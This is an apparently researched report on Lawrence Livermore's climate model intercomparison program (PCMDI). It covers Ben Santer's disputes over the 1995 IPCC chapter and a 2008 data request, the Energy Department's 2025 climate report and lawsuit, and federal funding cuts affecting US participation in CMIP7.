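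Researchers use climate models to predict the pattern each influence should produce. They measure how closely the observed changes match that pattern, then check how often a similar match occurs by chance in control runs, where nothing outside the climate system changes.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the predicted pattern is +1 in the lower layer and −1 in the upper one, and the observed changes are +0.5 and −0.6. Multiplying each predicted change by the observed one and adding the results gives a score of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If a brighter sun had warmed both layers by 0.5, the score would be zero. If the control runs almost never score above 0.3, chance is a poor explanation for 1.1.

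To detect a change in climate, scientists must show that it is too large to be natural variability, and to attribute it to people they must also rule out other plausible causes, as Physics Today explained in August 1996. Both depend on knowing how much the climate varies by itself. If models understate that variation, a chance resemblance will look rarer than it is. The 1996 dispute centred on uncertainty about this natural variation.

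### The 1995 IPCC chapter

Santer led the chapter on detection and attribution in the IPCC's second assessment report. He recalls in *Close Encounters of the Absurd Kind* (Santer, 2010) that at least two other scientists had turned the job down. His team was not complete until April 1994, months after work on the other chapters had begun, so its draft was less polished than the other chapters' drafts when governments met in Madrid in November 1995.

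In Madrid, 177 delegates from 96 countries had to approve the report's short summary word by word. According to Santer, the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations wanted a very weak statement about human influence, or none. On the last evening the delegates argued for hours over which adjective to put before "human influence", until the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, proposed "discernible". They approved the sentence "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

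Santer then revised the chapter. He told Physics Today that he spent two days in a hotel room in England going through comments received since 9 October, including those made in Madrid, and that he took full responsibility for every change.

The Global Climate Coalition, a group of businesses that opposed immediate cuts in greenhouse gases, compared the October draft with the published chapter. In May 1996 it circulated a nine-page analysis that accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing", meaning the removal of passages that cast doubt on attribution. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, made a similar charge in the Wall Street Journal on 12 June. Seitz, who chaired a conservative think tank called the George C. Marshall Institute, wrote in *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (Seitz, 1996) that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption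 of the peer-review process". A coalition spokesman took a milder position, telling Physics Today that the group did not oppose the report's conclusions but thought the changes made a human influence look more certain than it was.

Santer and 40 other scientists replied in the same newspaper. *An open letter to Ben Santer* (American Meteorological Society and UCAR, 1996) contains the full text of their reply. The scientists agreed that the chapter had changed after Madrid, but said that IPCC rules required the authors to respond to comments. They wrote that about a fifth of the chapter dealt with uncertainties, including those in the sentences Seitz had quoted as deleted.

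Santer later explained the largest deletion. His draft was the only one in the volume with a summary at both the beginning and the end, and reviewers had complained about the repetition. He cut the closing summary and moved about half of its content into the body of the chapter. The coalition could then list deleted statements without mentioning that the chapter covered the same points elsewhere.

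Bolin and the two co-chairs of the working group on climate science replied separately. They wrote that Seitz had mistaken a draft for the final version, and that the delegates in Madrid had accepted the chapters on condition that the authors revise them. Their best evidence was a comment the United States government had made before the meeting, asking that no chapter be final until the discussions in Madrid were over and that the authors then modify their text.

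That refutes the charge that Santer made unauthorised changes. Whether he made the chapter sound more certain is a matter of judgement. The October draft had concluded that the results "point towards a human influence on climate", and the scientists noted in their letter that the published executive summary kept this sentence. Physics Today quotes a passage from the published chapter in which the evidence points towards a "discernible" influence, followed immediately by a warning that uncertainties limit scientists' ability to measure its size. This wording is at most slightly stronger than the draft's.

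The newspaper printed Santer's letter without the names of the other 40 scientists, and it printed less than half of the letter from the IPCC's leaders. Seitz and another physicist, S. Fred Singer, wrote again in July, alleging that the changes were political. Santer answered them in *Reply to the Seitz, Singer, and Elsaesser letters* (1996).

On 25 July the leaders of the American Meteorological Society and UCAR, a consortium of universities, publicly supported Santer. They wrote that Seitz had gone beyond disagreeing with the science and had attacked a scientist's honesty. Their support is some evidence of outside trust, but UCAR wasn't neutral. It runs the National Center for Atmospheric Research, where three signers of Santer's letter worked. Nearly all the signers had helped write the report that Seitz was attacking, and the IPCC's leaders were defending their own procedures.

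The critics also attacked Santer's research. Singer said the chapter was based mainly on two papers by Santer's own team, but it cited more than 130, including fingerprint studies by about half a dozen groups. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist, argued that one of Santer's papers, published in Nature in 1996, held up only because the team had been selective about the period it studied. Santer's team repeated the analysis with a longer record, found stronger evidence for a human influence, and published the result in Nature that December. By 2021 the IPCC was calling human influence on the climate unequivocal.

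Neither Livermore nor the department is known to have made a public statement about the dispute in 1996. Santer's activities and honours suggest that he kept their confidence. They are listed in the CV attached to his evidence to a British inquiry, *Submission to "Climate Change E-Mails Review"* (Santer 2010). In July 1996 he presented his fingerprint work at a review of Livermore's environmental programs. In November 1997 he lectured on it to the laboratory's inertial confinement fusion program, which also serves weapons research. The department gave him its Ernest Orlando Lawrence Award in 2002 and a fellowship from BER in 2005. Livermore gave him a fellowship named after Edward Teller in 2003 and, in 2008, an award for his contributions to the IPCC's reports.

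### The data request of 2008

The next dispute was about temperatures in the tropics. Models predict that the tropical troposphere should warm more than the surface, but early satellite and balloon records suggested that it had cooled slightly. Better records later reduced the discrepancy. In December 2007 the International Journal of Climatology published a paper by David Douglass and others, who argued that the models and the observations still disagreed. Singer was a co-author, as was John Christy, who had developed one of the satellite records. Santer and his colleagues thought the paper's statistical test was badly wrong. In October 2008 they published their own analysis in the same journal, finding no fundamental inconsistency.

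Ten days later Steve McIntyre, a Canadian who runs the blog Climate Audit, asked Santer for the 49 monthly series of model temperatures used in the statistical analysis. He thought they would be one or two megabytes. Santer replied on 10 November that the model output was freely available and that McIntyre could easily do the remaining calculations himself. "I see no reason why I should do your work for you," he wrote, and asked McIntyre not to contact him again. *Santer Refuses Data Request* (McIntyre, 2008) reproduces the correspondence.

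The public output and the series McIntyre wanted were different things. Santer (2008), in *Information Regarding Synthetic Microwave Sounding Unit (MSU) Temperatures Calculated from CMIP-3 Archive*, describes how he got from one to the other:

1. The archive gave the air temperature at a number of separate heights for every grid cell and month.
2. Satellites don't measure temperature at a single height. They pick up microwaves from oxygen throughout a thick layer of air. Santer therefore gave each height a weight and added up the results, to estimate what a satellite would have measured in the simulated atmosphere. He did this for two overlapping layers, one reaching from the surface to about 8 kilometres and the other to about 18.
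3. For each month of the year, he subtracted the average for 1979 to 1999, which left the departures from normal.
4. He averaged these over large regions, including the tropics.

As an invented example of the second step, suppose the air warms by 0.2°C near the ground, 0.3°C in the middle and 0.4°C higher up, and the weights for these layers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The satellite would record 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.27°C of warming. Santer got his weights from Christy, a co-author of the paper Santer was disputing.

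Santer told a colleague that handing over the finished series "would defeat the very purpose of an audit". He had a point, because someone who starts again from the raw output can test the conclusion without inheriting the first team's mistakes. Douglass's team had done these calculations from the public archive and, according to Santer, got results similar to his. The two teams differed over the statistical tests. But McIntyre also had a point when he told the journal's editor that he was interested in the statistical properties of the series, not in putting them together. If he had made his own version and got a different answer, he would not have known whether the mistake was his or Santer's.

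The journal couldn't settle the matter because it did not require authors to archive data, as *Glenn McGregor* (McIntyre 2008) reported that December.

### How the laboratory handled the request

McIntyre turned to the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to request records from federal agencies. He first tried the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, where four of Santer's co-authors worked, but they had no copies of the series, according to Climate Audit's *Santer and the 4 NOAA Coauthors*. In mid-November he sent a request to the Department of Energy. NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, told him he was in a queue in a letter dated 10 December, which arrived in January. Climate Audit's *Submitted Article on Tropical Troposphere Trends* (2009) records his impatience with the delay. In one request, he asked for both the data and two years of Santer's emails about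 them.

Meanwhile, Santer's refusal had got him into trouble at work. In *Further fallout from our IJoC paper*, an email he later published, Santer (2008) told his co-authors that an official at the department's headquarters had read McIntyre's blog and written to a senior manager at Livermore. The official complained that Santer was bringing the laboratory into disrepute. Santer wrote that he was "getting sick of this kind of stuff". On this occasion, someone at the department sided with an outside critic who wanted more openness.

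PCMDI released the data on 14 January 2009 as 98 text files, two for each of the 49 simulations, along with Santer's guide to how he had made them. (The guide is dated January 2008, which must be a slip, since it cites the paper published that October.) The release did not include Santer's emails.

The people involved disagreed about why PCMDI released the data. Its director, David Bader, wrote to McIntyre on 30 January that the laboratory had acted voluntarily and had started preparing the files before the request reached it. Climate Audit's *Santer's Boss Seeks to "Clarify Mis-Impressions"* (2009) reproduces the letters. McIntyre asked why, in that case, Santer hadn't told him to wait. He also pointed out that the files unpacked into a folder named "FOIA", the usual abbreviation for the Act. Bader wrote in a second letter that the preparation had been a "low priority activity". When he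 heard about the request in December, he asked the laboratory's information officials whether 15 January would be an acceptable deadline, and they said it would. Santer wrote in 2010 that he had decided to release the files about a month after receiving the requests, because he wanted to get on with his research. Nobody seems to have ordered the release, but the request and the complaints very probably sped it up.

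The letters also partly show how the laboratory controlled unclassified work. Bader wrote that Livermore took two to four weeks to review a finished manuscript before it was submitted to a journal. The department told one of McIntyre's readers that the laboratory needed final approval from the site office of NNSA, the weapons agency, to post the climate data, which were a few megabytes of simulated temperatures. NNSA is not known to have objected.

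### An error in the released files

In May 2009 McIntyre plotted the files and found an absurd jump in one simulation, from a French model, with temperatures up to 13°C above normal in the early twentieth century. Climate Audit's *Mannian Collation by Santer* (2009) shows the graph. McIntyre acknowledged in the discussion that the error didn't affect the 2008 paper, which covered only 1979 to 1999, but he worried that it might have affected other studies.

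PCMDI withdrew the faulty numbers eleven months later. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Synthetic Microwave Sounding Unit (MSU) Datasets* explains the cause. The French group had supplied temperatures at 12 heights for the years before 1900 and at 17 after that, whereas the other models PCMDI had processed used the same heights throughout. PCMDI at first processed the French data as if the heights didn't change. It later corrected the model output in its archive, but Santer's series came from the earlier version. According to the laboratory, no PCMDI scientist had published anything based on the wrong numbers. The notice doesn't mention McIntyre.

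This is the best argument for releasing derived data as well as raw output. By the time of the correction, the French output in the archive was right. Someone who followed Santer's advice and started from that output would have got the right temperatures and never seen the mistake.

The release of the data settled the dispute about access but not the one about the tropics, because McIntyre's main scientific objection did not depend on the files. By the time Santer refused his request, McIntyre had already reproduced one of the paper's tables and extended the calculation. He found that the average of the models did differ significantly from the satellite record when he included observations up to 2006 or later. He and the economist Ross McKitrick made this argument in *The Consistency of Modeled and Observed Temperature Trends in the Tropical Troposphere*, a comment they submitted to the journal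 (McIntyre and McKitrick, 2009). Santer's team had used longer records for some of its tests but, according to McIntyre, not for this one.

After hackers published emails from the University of East Anglia in late 2009, Douglass and Christy accused Santer of conspiring to delay the printed version of their paper so that his reply could appear beside it. The two papers appeared in the same issue, almost a year after Douglass's had gone online. Santer said the editor had made that decision. But Santer had asked a member of the editorial board beforehand to have his paper treated as an independent contribution, so that Douglass's team would not automatically get the last word.

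### The department's climate report of 2025

The critics in the first two disputes were outsiders, but Santer's later opponents included the department that owned his laboratory. Santer told Carbon Brief that the trouble began in 2017, when he and his Livermore colleagues checked a statement to the Senate by Scott Pruitt, President Trump's nominee to lead the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Pruitt had said that satellites showed no significant warming since 1998. The scientists published a paper showing that he was wrong.

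Santer says that the department complained to Livermore's director, who called him to a meeting and told him that the administration could cut the money for his research and even for the laboratory. The department later cut his group's funding for work on the causes of climate change, and Santer reduced his paid hours so that younger colleagues could carry on. This is his recollection alone, and he presents the link between the paper and the cut as his opinion. Livermore had not stopped the paper from being published. The pressure Santer describes had little to do with weapons, since the department could have threatened a civilian laboratory in the same way.

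Santer had left Livermore by 29 July 2025, when the Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked its five authors. Two of them, Christy and McKitrick, had opposed Santer in the debate about tropical temperatures. On the same day, the EPA proposed to revoke its 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases. The proposal cited the report 16 times, according to the University of East Anglia, where Santer is an honorary professor.

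The report did use work by PCMDI scientists. Its section on the stratosphere cited a 2023 paper by Santer and his colleagues. They had found the human fingerprint in satellite data more clearly than ever before, especially in the upper stratosphere. Santer told Carbon Brief that the report cited the paper as if they had found no fingerprint. He told AFP that the report "completely misrepresents my work".

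He and three other scientists replied in February 2026 with *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2026). They showed that the troposphere had warmed and the stratosphere had cooled, as the models predict. Cooling in the lower stratosphere slowed early this century, but the models can reproduce that too.

In a second paper later that year, Santer's team tested the report's claim that the stratosphere had warmed since 2000 by comparing satellite records with CMIP6 simulations. According to the abstract, reprinted in Skeptical Science's *New Research for Week #36 2026* (2026), the report gave no data or references for this claim. The claim seems to have come from an unpublished graph of temperatures 15 to 20 kilometres above the tropics, in which the observed trends were wrong. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, traces the graph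 to a presentation by Steven Koonin, another of the report's authors. The CMIP6 simulations are public, so the report's authors could have made the same comparison before publishing.

Santer was not a neutral judge of the report, which used his own paper. He also sits on the board of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which sued the department over the report, as the group disclosed in *A Resounding Rejection of the US DOE's Sham "Climate Science" Report*. Other climate scientists criticised the report too, in a review organised by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025). They concluded that the report did not adequately represent the evidence that climate change is dangerous and caused by people. Kopp said the report had misrepresented his research as well. He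 said in The Guardian's *Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science* (2025) that scientists had produced the review in less than a month, after it became clear that the department wouldn't arrange one.

Neither PCMDI nor Livermore is known to have taken a public position on the report. But slides from the "Ambassador" lecture series at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory present satellite evidence for the fingerprint and then immediately discuss the report's treatment of it. This shows that a lecture carrying the laboratory's name could discuss the report, but it is poor evidence of how freely PCMDI's current staff could criticise it.

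### What the court decided

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires groups that advise the government to work largely in public. The department dissolved the group of authors in September 2025. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young of the federal court in Massachusetts declared that the group had been an advisory committee subject to the law. The department had therefore acted unlawfully, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026).

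The plaintiffs' victory was limited. According to the Climate Litigation Database, Young was satisfied that the government had made up for the secrecy by handing over its records, and he dismissed the EPA from the case. He ruled on how the department had run the group, not on whether its science was right. The EPA revoked the endangerment finding in February 2026. Late that month, the report was still on the department's website without a correction. *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (Tan, Waugh and Yoder, 2025), a case summary last updated on 8 February 2026, described the lawsuit as ongoing.

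### Did anyone object to the weapons laboratory?

The published attacks barely mention nuclear weapons. Seitz and the coalition complained about the IPCC's editing. McIntyre mentioned that Livermore belonged to "some arm of the U.S. nuclear administration", but only to explain who had sent him a letter that was slow to come. People who complained to Livermore and the department about Santer treated both as employers who could make him behave better. The department itself issued the 2025 report. The German scientists who began copying American climate data in 2026 were worried about the Trump administration.

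But the critics were not the people most likely to object to a nuclear laboratory. Someone who thinks that Washington exaggerates global warming has no particular reason to dislike one, and the chairman of a conservative think tank has even less. A peace campaigner or a physicist in Tehran might well object, but would have had little reason to join an argument about tropical temperatures. A scientist who refused on principle to work at or with Livermore would probably have gone elsewhere and left no record, so we can't judge from the disputes how many such people there were.

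Foreign climate scientists who dealt with Livermore seem to have trusted it. At least 22 signers of Santer's 1996 letter worked outside the United States, in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. In 1998 the World Meteorological Organization gave an international award to the Nature paper that Michaels had attacked. From 2003 to 2008 Santer sat on the group that reviewed the science of the Hadley Centre, the British government's climate research centre. The centre has its own model and could have picked a reviewer from almost anywhere.

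Praise from abroad at PCMDI's twentieth anniversary in 2009 is weaker evidence. Potter and colleagues report that Lennart Bengtsson, speaking by video from England, credited the program with improving the tools for developing and evaluating models. The department was hosting the event in honour of PCMDI's founder, so speakers were unlikely to criticise the program.

### Participation and citation as signs of trust

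According to Santer, more than 3,400 scientists around the world were analysing model output from the Livermore archive by early 2010. That shows how useful the archive was, but it is weak evidence of trust in the laboratory, because before CMIP5 anyone who wanted to compare the world's climate models had no other complete collection to use. The modelling groups had their own reasons to take part, since they wanted others to use and cite their simulations, and those citations credit the group that ran the model rather than the laboratory that hosted the output.

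Users still had to trust that PCMDI hadn't damaged or altered the files. For the raw output, they didn't have to rely on PCMDI's honesty alone, because each modelling group could compare the archive's copy with its own and would have had good reason to object if the two differed. Outsiders had no such check on Santer's processed temperatures until PCMDI released them.

Douglass, Singer and Christy rejected Santer's conclusions from the simulations, and all three accused him of misconduct at some point, but they too took the model data for their paper from the archive that his program ran.

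## Who pays for the program, and what happened when federal priorities changed?

Congress pays for PCMDI through the Department of Energy's civilian science budget. In both of his terms, President Trump proposed cutting about three quarters of the part of that budget that covers climate modelling. Congress rejected the cuts in the first term and seems to have rejected most of them for fiscal 2026. The American share of the work has shrunk anyway, because people have left, Livermore has closed its data server, and the department's role in CMIP7 was unclear for months.

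### How the money reaches PCMDI

Congress gives the Office of Science a budget for each fiscal year, which starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year. Part of that budget goes to BER's modelling program, which includes PCMDI's main funder, the regional and global modelling area. That area also supports other work, and an older Department of Energy page, *Climate and Environmental Sciences Division (CESD)*, lists PCMDI as one of several components.

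The department's budget requests give amounts for the modelling program and sometimes for the area within it, but not for PCMDI, so the table shows the nearest figures. The 1994 figure comes from GAO's *Global Warming* (1995), and the 2006 figure from CCSP, the government's Climate Change Science Program. The rest come from three Department of Energy budget requests: the 2012 figure from *FY 2014 Congressional Budget*, the 2016 figure from *Biological and Environmental Research* (a chapter of the fiscal 2018 request), and the figures for the last two years from *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025).

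| Fiscal year | PCMDI's area, in millions of dollars | All of the department's climate or earth system modelling, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Not given | 15.2 |
| 2006 | Not given | 27.0 |
| 2012 | 28.3 | 73.6 |
| 2016 | 30.1 | 98.7 |
| 2024 | Not given | 111.3 |
| 2025 | Not given | 109.3 |

The department changed its categories several times, and the figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the last column is a poor guide to growth. The department has been a major sponsor from early on, accounting for 36 percent of what five federal agencies told GAO they had spent on modelling global climate change in fiscal 1992 to 1994. Republican administrations have sometimes sought increases. For fiscal 2009, George W. Bush's administration asked to raise the department's two climate modelling lines from $31.0 million to $45.4 million, according to CCSP.

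Without a figure for PCMDI, we can only set an upper limit on its share of Livermore's budget. The laboratory spends well over $1 billion a year, so even if PCMDI had received all of the $30.1 million for its area in 2016, its share would have been less than 3 percent. The real share must be much smaller. If each of PCMDI's 16 people at Livermore cost $400,000 a year including overheads, which is only a guess, the staff would cost $6.4 million, well under 1 percent of the laboratory's budget.

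In *Review of DOE Climate Change Research Division* (2007), a report from BER's advisory committee (BERAC), an outside committee examined how the sponsor awarded such money. Universities and the department's laboratories competed for separate pools of research money, and the committee approved of this because the two do different kinds of work. But it found that the files on laboratory projects generally contained less than those on university projects. It also found the division short of staff and called the $6,000 travel budget "woefully inadequate" for visiting the projects. Each program manager worked more or less alone, without a deputy, so a program like PCMDI could depend heavily on one official in Washington.

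### Why archives and standards are hard to fund

Everyone who studies climate models benefits from a common file format and a complete archive, whether or not their government helped pay for them. A government that stops paying can keep using both as long as someone else maintains them. The costs fall on a few institutions, and each has to convince its sponsor to pay for a service with so many foreign users.

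CMIP has no central budget that could solve this problem. Durack and colleagues write that "many independently-funded efforts" have contributed to its infrastructure since CMIP5. For instance, the department paid for PCMDI's conversion software, while a French institute built the error register and a German centre issues the identifiers for citing data. This limits the damage when one sponsor leaves, but it also means no sponsor is responsible for making sure the whole system works.

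Research funding is a poor fit for services such as an archive. BERAC's committee had to judge whether the division encouraged enough "exploratory, high-risk research" and enough turnover among the scientists it funded. These criteria make sense for research grants, but an archive should avoid risk, and it works better when the people who understand it stay.

Archives also last longer than most grants. The first CMIP6 files appeared in May 2018. By the end of 2020 the modelling groups had published about 6.5 petabytes, less than half of what the archive held four years later. A three-year grant that began with the first files would have ended in 2021, but the groups were still adding 2.1 petabytes a year in 2024. With no operating money expected, ESGF's sites had to staff the CMIP6 network themselves.

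The department has tended to treat data management as something to cut or to merge with research. In the fiscal 2018 request it proposed reducing BER's data management line from $7.1 million to $1 million and using the rest for field observations, which would have left out model output. In the fiscal 2026 request it proposed moving data management into the modelling program, "to support the highest priority research proposals". Keeping an old archive running would then have had to compete with new science for the same money. (The requests don't show how much of the money for ESGF came from this line.)

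### The first round of proposed cuts

The department's climate staff had reason to worry even before Trump first took office. In December 2016 his transition team sent the department 74 questions. The team asked for the names of employees and contractors who had attended United Nations climate conferences in the previous five years. It also asked who had attended meetings on the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage done by each additional tonne of carbon dioxide. Scientists at Livermore count as contractors because a company runs the laboratory. The department replied that it would share public information but would not name individuals. The transition team then said nobody had authorised the questionnaire.

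The new administration's first full budget request, for fiscal 2018, proposed cuts similar in scale to those it would propose eight years later:

| Budget line, in millions of dollars | 2016 enacted | 2018 request | 2025 enacted | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BER | 609.0 | 349.0 | 870.0 | 394.9 |
| All earth system modelling | 98.7 | 27.2 | 109.3 | 30.0 |
| PCMDI's area within modelling | 30.1 | 12.6 | Not given | Not given |
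| Atmospheric research | 26.4 | 12.0 | 28.7 | 0 |
| Environmental system science | 63.2 | 20.0 | 82.8 | 0 |

A proposed cut would have taken 58 percent of the funding for PCMDI's area in 2018. The Department of Energy listed research on climate feedbacks among the activities it would eliminate or greatly reduce. PCMDI's scientists had studied one kind, cloud feedbacks, since FANGIO. The department prioritized its own model, E3SM, and renamed the subprogram from "Climate and Environmental Sciences" to "Earth and Environmental Systems Sciences".

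Yet the same chapter contains a good argument for PCMDI's work. The department wrote that American policymakers need up-to-date knowledge of how the country's models compare with foreign ones for international negotiations, and that model comparisons provide it. This gives the United States a reason to fund an international service even if its policymakers don't care about climate change.

Congress did not make the large cuts that the administration kept requesting. It gave BER $673 million for fiscal 2018 and raised that to $753 million by fiscal 2021. BER had $900 million by fiscal 2024.

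These totals don't show how PCMDI fared. According to the department's budget tables, Congress formally controls BER's research funding as a whole, so the department has some freedom to move money between the lines below that level. BER's growth is therefore compatible with Benjamin Santer's recollection that his group lost funding in these years.

### The requests for fiscal 2026 and 2027

The department had already shifted money away from environmental research in fiscal 2025. The Office of Science received $8.24 billion, the same as the year before, but BER's funding for earth and environmental sciences fell from $432.6 million to $369.2 million, while its funding for biology rose by $24 million. The budget line for modelling fell by only about 2 percent.

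The fiscal 2026 request, published in May 2025, went much further. It proposed $30 million to cover modelling and whatever survived of atmospheric research and environmental system science, which would lose their own budget lines. The three lines together had $220.7 million in fiscal 2025, so the proposed cut was 86 percent, and more if we include data management. Compared with the modelling line alone, the cut was 73 percent. The department also wanted to close the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, a program it had started in 1989.

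The Department of Energy's budget documents are inconsistent about what would remain. Its *Science/Budget in Brief FY 2026 Congressional Justification* states that earth system modelling and data management "are terminated". The full request still includes $30 million for modelling, mainly for AI-driven predictions of environmental conditions that affect the energy system. Its description of the modelling program doesn't mention PCMDI or CMIP.

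In the same request, the department asked to raise spending on nuclear weapons from $19.3 billion to $24.9 billion. The modelling line's entire 2025 budget was about 2 percent of that increase. Livermore's main sponsor stood to gain billions of dollars, while PCMDI's sponsor stood to lose more than half of its budget. The weapons increase did little to help PCMDI because Congress appropriates money for weapons and civilian science separately.

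Congress again seems to have refused most of the cuts. The evidence is indirect and comes from the administration's request for fiscal 2027, which *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) described in April 2026. The administration requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, a cut of 13 percent, so the office must have had about $8.2 billion in fiscal 2026, over a billion more than the administration had requested for that year. The 2027 request would also cut BER by 54 percent and modelling by 76 percent. Those figures are close to the cuts proposed the year before, which would be odd if Congress had already made the earlier cuts. The department also asked again to close the radiation measurement facility, and its 2027 request would end most data management.

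Even an enacted budget doesn't guarantee that an agency will get the money. Harvey reports that in February 2026 the White House withheld money Congress had approved in January for NASA's science missions.

### What the cuts would do to E3SM and to PCMDI

The harshest wording in the fiscal 2026 request concerns E3SM: "Any Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM) activities involving climate are terminated." The sentence appears in the column for fiscal 2025, which was already under way, so it may describe a decision the department had already made. The model would still be used for predictions from a season to about ten years ahead.

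That limit would make it hard for E3SM to take part in CMIP, because it is difficult to see how any of the compulsory experiments could count as non-climate work. Yi Yao, who has used E3SM to study irrigation, raised a similar problem in Undark's *Earth Models Can Predict the Planet’s Future, But Not Their Own*. He said it would be very difficult to leave climate out completely because the atmosphere is an important part of the Earth system.

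The sentence about E3SM doesn't apply to PCMDI, and the two projects have different leaders. E3SM's *Leadership Team in Phase 3* lists a principal investigator at Livermore, a chief scientist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and a chief computational scientist at Sandia, another weapons laboratory. But both projects get money from the same modelling program and share some people. PCMDI's staff page of August 2025 lists Peter Caldwell, E3SM's principal investigator, and Chris Golaz, who heads E3SM's coupled model group, as affiliated scientists. If Livermore had to lay off E3SM's scientists, PCMDI would lose some of its closest colleagues even with its own budget unchanged.

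PCMDI's work would probably be easier for others to take over than E3SM's. John Baez, a mathematician who helped copy American climate data during Trump's first term, told Undark that a European government could in principle adopt E3SM. David Lawrence, a scientist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) who led the development of a similar model, replied in effect that the code is of little use without people who know how to run it. Like E3SM's code, PCMDI's software and standards are public, but scientists in several countries already help maintain them and European centres hold much of the data.

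### The reasons for the cuts and the objections

In 2017 the department justified its request mainly by saying it wanted to concentrate on more fundamental research and its core missions. By 2025 the administration was attacking climate research openly. The White House wrote in its summary of the fiscal 2026 budget that it "reduces funding for climate change and Green New Scam research", a play on the Green New Deal, a set of climate and economic policies that some Democrats support. A year later it wrote "eliminates" instead of "reduces". The administration wanted to spend more of the science budget on AI, quantum information, fusion and critical minerals, and to direct the remaining modelling toward expanding energy production.

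A government is entitled to prefer fusion to climate research, and neither request includes a claim that PCMDI did its work badly. Critics question whether priorities are the whole explanation. Andrew Dessler, the climate scientist who helped organise the review of the department's 2025 climate report, told Undark that he saw "a push to get rid of science that can be used to regulate", on pesticides as well as carbon. The fiscal 2026 request partly fits his reading of the motive, since it keeps the model and removes the climate research, but it would fit a simple dislike of climate spending equally well.

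Paul Durack, formerly of PCMDI, argues that the cuts conflict with the administration's goals. If the United States doesn't use its computers for CMIP7, he told Harvey, the data will never be stored in the country, which hurts any plan to build a large pool of data for AI tools. Anyone can download the files, but copying several petabytes takes months and requires somewhere to store them, as the team that moved Livermore's archive in 2022 found.

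Other users would notice too. John Dunne of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), who co-chairs the CMIP Panel, said that members of the military, the Army Corps of Engineers and insurance experts occasionally visit his modelling laboratory. He cited these visits as evidence that the government finds CMIP data useful for planning.

Dessler worried most about losing people. A later Congress can restore a budget much faster than the decades it takes to train a senior scientist.

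### Who left, and what scientists could say

Durack's move to Western Australia is the only well-documented recent departure from PCMDI. Harvey gives no reason for it, so we can't attribute it to the cuts. Durack had been one of the program's main links to CMIP, and he remained on a panel that helps run the project, so CMIP kept his knowledge. But Livermore lost a scientist who had written much of the project's history and looked after some of its standards, which is a large loss for such a small group.

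NOAA's losses were far larger, with more than 2,000 employees leaving in 2025 through layoffs, early retirement and other reductions. They included modelling experts who would have helped with CMIP7. Dunne described a "scramble" to make sure his laboratory still had all the skills it needed.

In May 2025 a local newspaper, The Independent, quoted an internal Livermore publication as saying that the laboratory "has been directed to reword or remove specific words and phrases", including "climate change", from its public communications. A laboratory spokesman declined to comment when Undark asked about this report, and turned down requests for interviews about E3SM without explaining why. Undark also found that information had been removed from E3SM's website.

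NCAR, a civilian centre, faced this pressure too and had recently removed the word "climate" from the name of one of its laboratories. David Lawrence, who works at NCAR, was still free to give Undark an interview, but at Livermore a press office refused the request for interviews.

### American participation in CMIP7

Four American modelling groups usually contribute to CMIP. When Harvey asked about their plans in March 2026, none of them could look forward to a normal phase:

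| Group | Plans for CMIP7 in March 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| NOAA | To continue with the money Congress had provided | Loss of experienced staff |
| NASA | To take part | White House withholding science funds |
| NCAR | Operating as normal while waiting for guidance | Administration's plan to dismantle the centre |
| Department of Energy | Unclear | Requests to end E3SM's climate work |

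NCAR's position was the most precarious. The White House announced in December 2025 that it intended to break up the centre, and according to Scientific American the plan included closing its best-known building, the Mesa Laboratory in Boulder. In February the National Science Foundation, which funds NCAR, said it would hand the centre's supercomputing facility to another operator.

The department had contributed fewer simulations to past phases than the other three, so CMIP would lose less data without E3SM than without NOAA's models. The department's work on data standards and storage would be harder to replace, and Harvey could not establish whether that work would continue either. A Livermore spokesman told her that several staff members were out of the office and he couldn't answer her questions before publication. Durack said that American leadership in CMIP had been "quite diminished"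 for at least the past year.

Some of the standards work continued. A new version of CMOR, PCMDI's conversion software, came out two months after Harvey's article. The release does not indicate whether E3SM will submit any simulations.

Nobody expects CMIP7 to stop. Dunne's worst case was that, with less American involvement, its simulations might be no better than CMIP6's.

### One petabyte for fifteen

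Harvey reports that American groups contributed about 1 petabyte of data to CMIP6 and gained access to about 15, which she presents as a return of many times the government's investment. Her figures are roughly right. Durack and colleagues put the whole archive at more than 15 petabytes in December 2024. That total includes the American data, so other countries supplied about 14.

The ratio is still a poor argument for taking part, because American scientists could have downloaded the other 14 petabytes even if the American groups had contributed nothing. A budget official looking for savings might well conclude that the country should let others pay.

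But every country could reach the same conclusion. Suppose fifteen countries contribute one petabyte each, so that each has access to fifteen. Any one of them could stop contributing and still have access to fourteen, but if they all stopped, the archive would be empty. The fifteen-to-one ratio measures what each country gains when they all cooperate, rather than what one country gains by continuing to contribute.

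It also compares amounts of storage, which are a bad measure of both cost and value. The American petabyte cost far more to produce than to store, since the groups first had to build the models and run them on supercomputers. The department then paid to keep copies of much of the archive at three laboratories. Scientists can also learn more from a short, well-chosen experiment than from a much larger set of files that hardly anyone opens.

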